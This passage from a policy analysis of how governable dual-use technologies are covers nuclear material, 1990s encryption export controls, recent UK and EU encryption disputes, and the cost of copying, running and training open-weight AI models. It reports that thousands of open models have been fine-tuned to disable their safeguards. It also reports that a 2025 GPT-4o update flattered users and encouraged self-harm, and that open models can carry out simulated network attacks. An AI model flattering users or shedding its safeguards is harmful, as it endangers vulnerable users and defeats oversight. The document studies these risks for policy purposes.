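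That claim may be too strong. North Korea chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this enlarged its stockpile, though its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. No one can know how Iran or Libya would have fared without Khan. The case still shows that a recipient with the plans may need a lot of work to build a working machine. The protection this gives depends on how much work is left. Building a centrifuge takes years of engineering, whereas some software runs as soon as someone copies it.

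Montgomery expects digital technologies to be harder to contain at the first stage but to face the same obstacles at later stages. For instance, anyone can email a design for a 3D-printed centrifuge part, but the recipient still needs a suitable printer, skilled staff and metal powders, some of which are under export control.

### Why nuclear material does well

Nuclear material passes most of these tests. Tucker points out that weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make, do not occur in nature, have few civilian uses and give off radiation that instruments can detect from a distance. Dangerous bacteria and viruses do occur in nature, and because they multiply, an inspector cannot check a laboratory's stock by counting it.

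In *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of a volume comparing nuclear, biological and information technology, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the most governable of the three and information technology as the least. Harris also reports that in the mid-2010s fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and fewer than ten supplied that technology or nuclear reactors.

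Nuclear technology does badly on the test of whether military uses can be separated from civilian ones. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so a ban on bomb-making equipment would also ban much of the equipment for civilian fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left enrichment legal and relied on international inspectors to check what happened to the material. According to Vaynman and Volpe, governments accepted this because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little else from visiting them. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no fears about the country's other defences.

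### Reducing the lists to four criteria

Most of the features in these lists matter because they can make a rule fail in one of four ways. A government can keep a technology away from people who would misuse it only if the technology is hard to get. It can allow the technology and restrict its harmful uses only if it can separate them from the useful ones. Either way, it has to find out whether people obey, and it needs someone it can give orders to.

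| Criterion | Meaning | Features it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion cost | What one more person or group must spend in money, equipment, skill and time to get a working version | Tucker: accessibility and ease of misuse. Montgomery: the obstacles to adoption. |
| Dual-use entanglement | The degree to which harmful and useful applications rest on the same object or ability, so that restricting one restricts the other | Vaynman and Volpe: distinguishability and integration. |
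| Verification | Finding out whether people are obeying a rule, at a tolerable cost and level of intrusion | Vaynman and Volpe: distinguishability, and the secrets that inspections expose. Sastry and colleagues: detectability and quantifiability. |
| Enforcement points | People or firms that the technology must pass through and that a government can find, instruct and punish | Sastry and colleagues: excludability and concentrated supply. Tucker: international diffusion. |

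The reduction leaves out two of Tucker's criteria, size of harm and imminence, which affect how much compliance a rule needs and how soon, but not how hard compliance is to get.

It also leaves out timing, which Tucker covers under maturity and rate of advance. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) makes timing central, using nuclear power and synthetic biology as cases. Early on, states know too little about a technology and differ too much in their capacities to agree on ambitious rules. Later they could agree on more, but by then industries and institutions have grown up around the old rules. The four criteria can account for timing only if someone reapplies them as the technology changes.

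Political will is the largest omission. American drug and biotechnology companies opposed on-site inspections during the failed talks to add compliance checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. Harris concludes that governments seldom accept limits on their own use of a technology unless lives are at stake. She suggests this is partly why states had made no concerted effort to control cyber weapons, which had not yet killed anyone directly.

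Whether a technology is misused also depends on motive. Sweden, Switzerland and Japan explored nuclear weapons but went no further, which Montgomery attributes largely to a lack of clear motive. In the early 1950s the British chemical weapons establishment at Porton Down asked chemical companies to report any highly toxic compounds they found. One was Amiton, a pesticide too poisonous for farm use, which Porton Down turned into the nerve agent VG. The case study of VG in Tucker's volume presents this as a deliberate choice by officials, not an inevitable result of the chemical's properties. Moodie therefore criticised Tucker for assuming that somebody would want to misuse each technology. The four criteria share this weakness, because they indicate how hard it would be for a government that wants a rule to enforce it against people who want to break it.

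The criteria overlap. Entanglement makes verification harder when harmful and useful versions of a technology look alike. An entangled technology can still be verifiable, as with enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure even though the same plant serves harmful and useful purposes. Similarly, a high diffusion cost tends to create enforcement points because an expensive technology usually has few suppliers. As the cost falls, those points become less useful because people can get the technology elsewhere or make it themselves.

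Averaging the four criteria, as Tucker averaged his ratings, would therefore be a mistake. It would count some facts twice and hide the possibility that one strong point is enough to make a technology governable. Tucker noticed such a case in synthetic biology, which should be hard to govern because it draws on many disciplines. But most of the work depends on synthetic DNA, and in 2010 about fifty companies worldwide made gene-length pieces to order. Many of them already screened their customers and checked orders for dangerous sequences.

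## The cost of diffusion: the case of encryption software

Diffusion cost, the first of the four criteria, is what a newcomer must spend to get a working version of a technology. A technology can be nearly free to copy and still very hard to use, so it helps to split the cost into four parts:

- Getting a copy: the price and trouble of obtaining the object, the file or the plans.
- Equipment: the machines and materials it takes to run the copy.
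- Skill: what the user has to know, including tacit knowledge.
- Independent making: what it would cost to produce a version from scratch if nobody would supply one.

A.Q. Khan's centrifuge plans were easy to copy, but his customers lacked the equipment and skill to use them. Encryption software is easy to copy and takes little equipment or skill to use. The United States spent most of the 1990s trying to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, and that attempt is a good test of how much easy diffusion limits a government's control.

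Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper may have to try:

number of possible keys = 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the key in bits

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's standard cipher from 1977, used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. No machine can try every 128-bit key. The disputes of the 1990s were largely about whether foreigners should have software with keys that long.

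### Export controls and PGP

American law treated encryption software as a munition. Anyone could use it within the United States without permission, but exporting it required a State Department licence, as exporting weapons did. A senior official said in a court filing that encryption could hide the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers from American intelligence. By the early 1990s the department routinely allowed the export of mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape and Microsoft made versions of their web browsers with weaker encryption for foreign customers.

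In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email on an ordinary personal computer. Friends posted it on American bulletin boards and online discussion groups, and people abroad soon had it. Zimmermann designed the first version's cipher himself, and it turned out to be weak. The following year, developers in Europe and New Zealand released version 2 with a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland, so the program no longer depended on anything that the State Department could license.

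Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction would not have removed the copies of his program already in circulation. But the rules did frighten people whom the government could identify. Evidence in a later lawsuit included a State Department finding that someone had violated the rules by posting an encryption program online, and a statement by Peter Junger, a law professor, that he had held back his own work for fear of the rules.

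Under the 1996 version of the export rules, people could also export a book of encryption source code freely, but they needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. In 1997 supporters took the printed source code of PGP 5.0 to Europe, where more than 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages. Once they had rebuilt the program, anyone else could download it for free.

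The skill needed to use encryption software was the one barrier that stayed high. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave PGP 5.0 to 12 volunteers in the late 1990s, only four managed to sign and encrypt a message correctly within 90 minutes. Anyone determined to hide something could learn to use PGP, but most people would not make the effort.

### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to popularise encryption that the police could decrypt. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the Clipper chip for telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of it, an arrangement called key escrow. With every call the chip sent that call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves of the permanent key,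 decrypt the call's key and listen.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,536 tries on average. The call would then go through encrypted, and the police would be unable to unlock it.

The Clipper chip failed commercially. AT&T built a telephone around it, but hardly anyone outside the government bought one. The cipher was secret, so outside experts could not check it, and foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose calls American police could decode. The chip was hard to copy because it was hardware, but this did not help the government because people could use PGP for free instead.

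In 1996 the administration tried using export permission as a reward. Companies could export encryption of any strength if someone kept a spare key that the authorities could obtain. Until January 1999 they could also export 56-bit products without spare keys, on condition that they were developing products with them. American companies complained that this ruined their reputation abroad, since foreign rivals could tell customers that every American product had a back door.

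Other governments mostly declined to follow. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, found that many countries had recently rejected key escrow. France had come closer than any other Western democracy to a rule on possession, since it required official permission to use strong encryption even at home. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would end this requirement, arguing that it heavily restricted ordinary users but did little to help the authorities against criminals.

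### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and the academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and the department then conceded that it did not restrict the paper.

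A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. That December President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules, and Bernstein won against those too. On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher explained that programmers write source code for other people to read and can use it to express ideas. Requiring permission to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts very rarely allow.

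Officials could refuse an export licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", and no court could review the refusal. Once an application went to the president, no deadline applied. The rules also counted posting code online as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from accessing it, so they restricted what Americans could publish to one another.

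Fletcher's reasoning depended on people reading source code, so it would not automatically cover files that nobody reads, such as model weights. Even for source code, his reasoning never became binding law, because the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000. That same month, a different appeals court held in Junger's lawsuit that the First Amendment protects source code.

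### Foreign competitors and the end of the controls

Industry's main argument was that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. To test this, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, and asked for tips on specialist mailing lists. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The team obtained some of the foreign products through ordinary sales channels or downloads, and judged them about as good as American ones on average.

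Their report also repeats the story of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so Brokat sold it to them. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, so the American companies had lost much more than encryption sales.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP by then. The count of products is probably sound, but the survey didn't count users. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary programs. If so, the controls gave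 American intelligence some help, because most foreigners used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for years it was weak.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products of any key length to all but a few embargoed countries after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

Easy copying alone cannot explain why the government relaxed the controls, because PGP had been abroad since 1991 and the controls lasted almost nine more years. Bernstein's lawsuit probably explains the lenient treatment of source code. But Bernstein wanted only to publish, and the new rules also freed large companies' commercial products, which no court had required. Commercial pressure is the most likely reason for that. On its project page, CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic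 Products*, George Washington University credits the survey Hoffman ran there with "arguably leading to changes". Easy copying helped both the lawsuit and the commercial campaign, because it left the government unable to show that the controls kept strong encryption from the terrorists and smugglers it had cited.

### Foreign substitutes in 2016

The argument returned when American and British officials began asking for back doors, meaning deliberate ways for the authorities to read encrypted data. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the earlier count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and published the two sets of results side by side.

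| | 1999 survey | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the United States | 805 | 546 |
| Countries outside the United States | 35 | 54 |
| American products | not updated | 304 |
| Largest foreign producer | United Kingdom (139) | Germany (112) |

The count of foreign encryption products fell, but both teams regarded their totals as minimums, and very few products appear in both lists. The 546 foreign products counted in 2016 included 104 for encrypting messages and 47 for encrypting files. Of the 546, 44 percent were free and 34 percent were open source.

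Some of these products can also move to other countries. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued work on its code in France, Germany and Tanzania. The phone company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year.

Schneier and colleagues concluded that a back door law would be ineffective because clever criminals would switch to a foreign product, leaving only stupid or lazy ones. They thought the police could catch the lazy ones anyway. The survey shows that switching is possible but has no data on how many criminals would do it. In a 2018 essay, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply change services once they learned of such a scheme.

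EncroChat gives some support to both views. Its roughly 60,000 users, many of them criminals, had left ordinary phones for expensive encrypted handsets. Yet they all relied on one company's servers, and in 2020 French and Dutch police got into the system and read their messages. By 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple encrypts its customers' iCloud backups, but by default it holds the keys and can hand over data when a court orders it to. Customers who turn on the option called Advanced Data Protection keep the keys for most of their data on their own devices, so Apple cannot hand over that data in readable form. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government send a company a secret "technical capability notice" requiring it to keep the ability to help investigators. News of such a notice to Apple leaked in February 2025, and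 that month Apple stopped offering the option to new users in Britain.

The first notice reportedly covered Apple users everywhere, and President Trump and his director of national intelligence objected publicly. Britain narrowed the demand to British users after losing that dispute, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). Apple then filed a second complaint with the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, as the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) reported in August.

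On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the notice exists. The government had argued that confirming it would damage national security. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the judges did not rule on whether the notice is lawful, and that a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027. New British users still can't turn the option on. Those who already have it will have to switch it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had set no deadline as of late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

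One letter to Apple changed what millions of people can do with their phones, although they could all still download VeraCrypt, the French successor to TrueCrypt, and encrypt their files with it. Britain did not clearly get what it wanted, since Apple removed a feature and says it has never built a back door. But Apple can read backups made without that feature.

### The European Union's message-scanning proposal

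In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". Under end-to-end encryption only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so the service cannot scan messages on its own servers. It would have to use client-side scanning, which checks messages on the user's phone before they are encrypted. Some leading cryptographers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception carried out on every device.

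Governments retreated from compulsory scanning in stages. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the explicit obligation from its position in November 2025. In July 2026 the EU adopted a temporary regulation that lets providers scan voluntarily until April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan on this basis. Negotiators had also provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law, according to another anoni.net digest, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

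That agreement has since come under strain. A document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The European Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific suspects and require a judge's approval. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The final round of talks is due on 8 December, and the main points are still open.

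The dispute is mostly about whether scanning everybody's messages is lawful and proportionate. The EU could make Meta do it. A smaller service might leave the EU instead, as Signal has said it would, and an abuser who encrypts pictures with a separate program before sending them would escape any scan. The rule would still have a point, because each abuser the police find is worth finding even if others get away.

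Rules that try to keep software from people, whether by banning its export or its possession, therefore fail when the software is easy to copy, because one leaked copy can supply everybody. Easy copying does much less to weaken rules on large providers, since most people keep their phone's default settings. Whether such rules are enough depends on the harm. Britain's order may well let detectives read a careless fraudster's backups, but it won't help them read the plans a terrorist cell keeps in VeraCrypt.

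## What it costs to copy, run and modify an open-weight model

One programmer wrote the encryption program PGP, and an ordinary home computer could run it. A large open-weight model is almost as cheap to copy as PGP, but running it takes expensive machines, and building one from scratch takes a well-funded company.

### Copying the files

Kimi K3 is free to download, and its 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit internet connection or a day and a half over a 100-megabit one. Most open models are much smaller. gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, gets more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The number of users is probably lower, since one person or automated system can download the same files many times.

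Other people soon post their own copies. By 28 July, a day after K3's release, someone had uploaded *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a version made about 40 percent smaller by rounding the weights more coarsely. The uploader did not have enough hardware to run it and relied on other users to test it. Another upload, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, stores the model in a different number format.

Because of these copies, a developer cannot withdraw a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the old version back. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Deleting the files from Hugging Face would make the model harder to find, but anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it.

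### Running the model

A computer needs enough fast memory to hold all of a model's weights:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers have often stored weights as 16-bit numbers. At that precision, a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits (quantisation) cuts this to 500 gigabytes. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a rounded version of Moonshot's earlier one-trillion-weight model, takes up about 75 percent less space than the original. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released with open weights in October, also has one trillion weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The largest consumer graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory.

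K3 uses only a small share of its weights for each token, but it may use different ones for the next, so the machine has to keep all of them accessible. Some people store part of a model in slower memory or on disk and accept very slow answers.

The table lists the minimum hardware needed to hold each of four models and run it at full speed. The rents assume an illustrative $4 per chip per hour, but real prices vary with the chip, supplier and contract length. The memory figures are minimums because the machine also has to store some working data for each conversation.

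| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory | None |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre chip | $4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips | $32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB (1.56 TB in practice) | A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips | $32 |

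Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Together, the chips have far more memory than the files need, and they let the system answer many users quickly. At the same assumed price, 64 chips would cost $256 an hour, or about $2.2 million a year.

Costs are falling quickly, partly because small models keep improving. Researchers found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the best models, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. K3 will not fit on a desktop computer next year, but a much smaller model may perform about as well.

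Prices from hosts have fallen too. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of using open models with that of the older closed models they had caught up with. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per hacking task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, counting only tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These are list prices, so they reflect each company's profit margins as well as its computing costs.

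Skill is less of an obstacle than it was with PGP. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people without training run small models on their own computers, and using K3 through a host only requires typing. K3 can also do work that its user lacks the skill to do. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 its initial access, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

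Open-weight models cost almost nothing to copy, but the largest are expensive to run at scale. How much that expense protects people depends on how much computation a harm takes. If a fraudster used K3 to hold a million conversations and write 5,000 tokens in each, the replies alone would cost $75,000 at its usual price of $15 per million output tokens. A smaller model would cost less and may well be good enough for writing to victims. A single attack can be far cheaper, even if it needs the best open model. In October, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each.

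The cheapest way to use a large model is through a hosting company, which spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. A user who does not want the company to see their requests must rent chips from a cloud company or buy a server for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Fine-tuning and further training

The amount of arithmetic in training is roughly:

operations = 6 × active weights × tokens

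Training a model takes about two operations per weight to predict each token and four more to work out the correction. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion weights for each token. By this formula, K2's training text was about 15.6 trillion tokens long.

Fine-tuning K2 on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1.5 million times fewer than its original training. A chip that sustained 300 trillion operations a second could do the arithmetic in under two hours. The machine still has to hold a trillion weights, so for a large model the memory costs more than the computation. Low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut, saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. A hobbyist can afford to fine-tune a model that fits on a single graphics card.

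Fine-tuning on this scale can weaken a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Making a model more capable takes more work, but not necessarily a new base model. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed every improvement to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software by itself. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

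Anyone with the GLM-5.2 files therefore had the base that Zhipu used for GLM-5.3, but a newcomer would have to pay for its own chips, training tasks and staff. A rule that applied only when a company trained a new base model would not have covered GLM-5.3.

### Training a model from scratch

Few organisations can afford to make a leading open model on their own. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million in chip rental, excluding earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. At V3's price per operation, V4 Pro's run would cost about $16 million. Moonshot's K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so training it on as much text as K2 would also take nearly 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot may have used more text, and post-training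 adds to the cost.

These sums are small for a large technology company but far more than a criminal gang could afford. They also exclude the largest expense, a research team that knows how to spend the money well and the failed runs it learned from.

Matching a frontier model's abilities takes much less computation than reaching them first. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's combined index of abilities, close to GPT-5's 150, after training with about an eleventh as much computation.

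The number of companies that can do this is growing. In mid-October, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the American startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open models would have beaten the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, now the best American open model. If a government stopped its own companies from publishing weights, users would still have many foreign substitutes, as they did when the United States restricted encryption exports. But a lone programmer could write a good encryption program, whereas a few dozen companies make these models.

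### The dispute over distillation

One possible reason that it is cheap to follow a leading AI company is distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This gives it worked examples of skills that the leading company spent heavily to develop.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He said that Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and Nvidia servers in Thailand subject to American export rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts Anthropic's separate claim that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges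 with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Others think distillation explains little of K3's ability. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not believe that K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". Ball's opinion carries some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot and would gain from the opposite conclusion. Lambert also thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it matters less as training methods change.

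The dates partly support the sceptics. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts 177 days from Claude Fable 5 to 3 December, which puts Fable's release on 9 June. Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. That is enough time to use Fable's answers in post-training, but the base model must have been largely finished when Fable came out.

The volume of text is also small. If each of the 16 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text used to train K2. That is too little to replace a model's original training, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can change how a model works through a problem.

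K3's results on hacking tests are harder to interpret. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never gained full control of the target when asked to exploit 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain the gap, because closed models refuse many hacking requests and their answers would therefore contain few examples to copy. But K3 might also have done badly because Moonshot had less computing power for this kind of training.

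K3 probably got some of its polish from other companies' models and most of its ability from Moonshot's own training, though nobody outside Moonshot can measure how much each contributed. The split affects what governments can do. If open developers need closed models' answers to keep up, American companies could slow them by policing their users' accounts. Otherwise, the only limits on them are chips, money and talent.

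### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates range from two months to almost a year, mainly because researchers measure different abilities and define catching up differently.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | General ability | Less than a year |
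| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over January to May | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

Raschka's method is the simplest. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and none had by 3 December, so it had reached 93 days. By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

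Epoch AI calculates how far open models lag behind closed ones on every day in its period and averages the results, so its estimate doesn't depend on the day of a release. The average is four months if an open model counts as having caught up once the closed model's lead is too small to be statistically clear. It rises to six months if the open model's central score must be higher than the closed model's. Epoch warns that even six months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder towards the public ones, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models.

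AISI uses its own tests, which partly avoids the first problem. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. The gap had broadly held by December 2026, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and neither model completed the hardest one.

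A lag of a few months matters more when abilities are growing quickly. The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In a fit to METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months. The lead in task length is then:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

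When the best open model can handle a seven-hour task, the best closed model can handle one of about twelve hours. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but AISI's latest results show the gap holding steady.

During those months, people can use the new ability only through a company that can watch for misuse and block it, and defenders can fix the vulnerabilities it exposes. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 then made a similar ability available to everyone. The head start protects only people whose software has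 been repaired. Epoch's Firefox attacks worked because users had not yet received the fixes.

A lag before a model's release can also reduce the total harm it does, even though the release is permanent. The cipher in PGP hid messages as well in 1999 as it had in 1992, but a model's skill at breaking into computers loses value as people fix the flaws it can find, so a model released six months later may find fewer targets. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, however, its advice would remain just as useful years later unless vaccines or other defences had improved.

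## Entangled good and bad uses: the case of gene editing

A government can live with cheap copying if it can ban a technology's harmful uses and leave the useful ones alone. Dual-use entanglement, the next of the four criteria, determines how far it can do so. It comes in roughly three grades:

- Separate objects: the harmful version is a different thing with little other use. A ban on nerve-agent bombs costs farmers nothing, even though some pesticides are chemical relatives of nerve agents.
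- One object with separable uses: the same thing serves both purposes, but the harmful use needs a further step, place or material that a rule can single out. Uranium enrichment is an example, because inspectors can measure whether a plant has made reactor fuel or bomb material.
- One ability serving both: the knowledge that does good is also the knowledge that does harm. Someone who understands why a strain of flu spreads easily can use that to prepare a vaccine or to look for a worse strain.

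Vaynman and Volpe's distinguishability is whether an outsider can tell two uses apart, whereas entanglement is how much a ban on one use would hinder the other. Official definitions of "dual use" reveal little about entanglement. Harris, Acton and Lin's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* quotes the European Commission's definition, which covers any item with both civil and military uses and so applies equally to a computer chip and a centrifuge.

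In his foreword to Tucker's book, quoted in the Arms Control Association review, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote that the nuclear genie stands alone, while the biological and chemical genies are "Siamese twins with one set of vital organs". He meant that the harmful uses cannot be eliminated without losing the good ones. This makes nuclear weapons sound more separate from peaceful technology than they are, but it describes biology laboratories fairly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore bans agents by purpose. As INSS's *Bold New Bioweapons* notes, it forbids them in "types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a state may keep a deadly microbe to make a vaccine against it.

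### What CRISPR does

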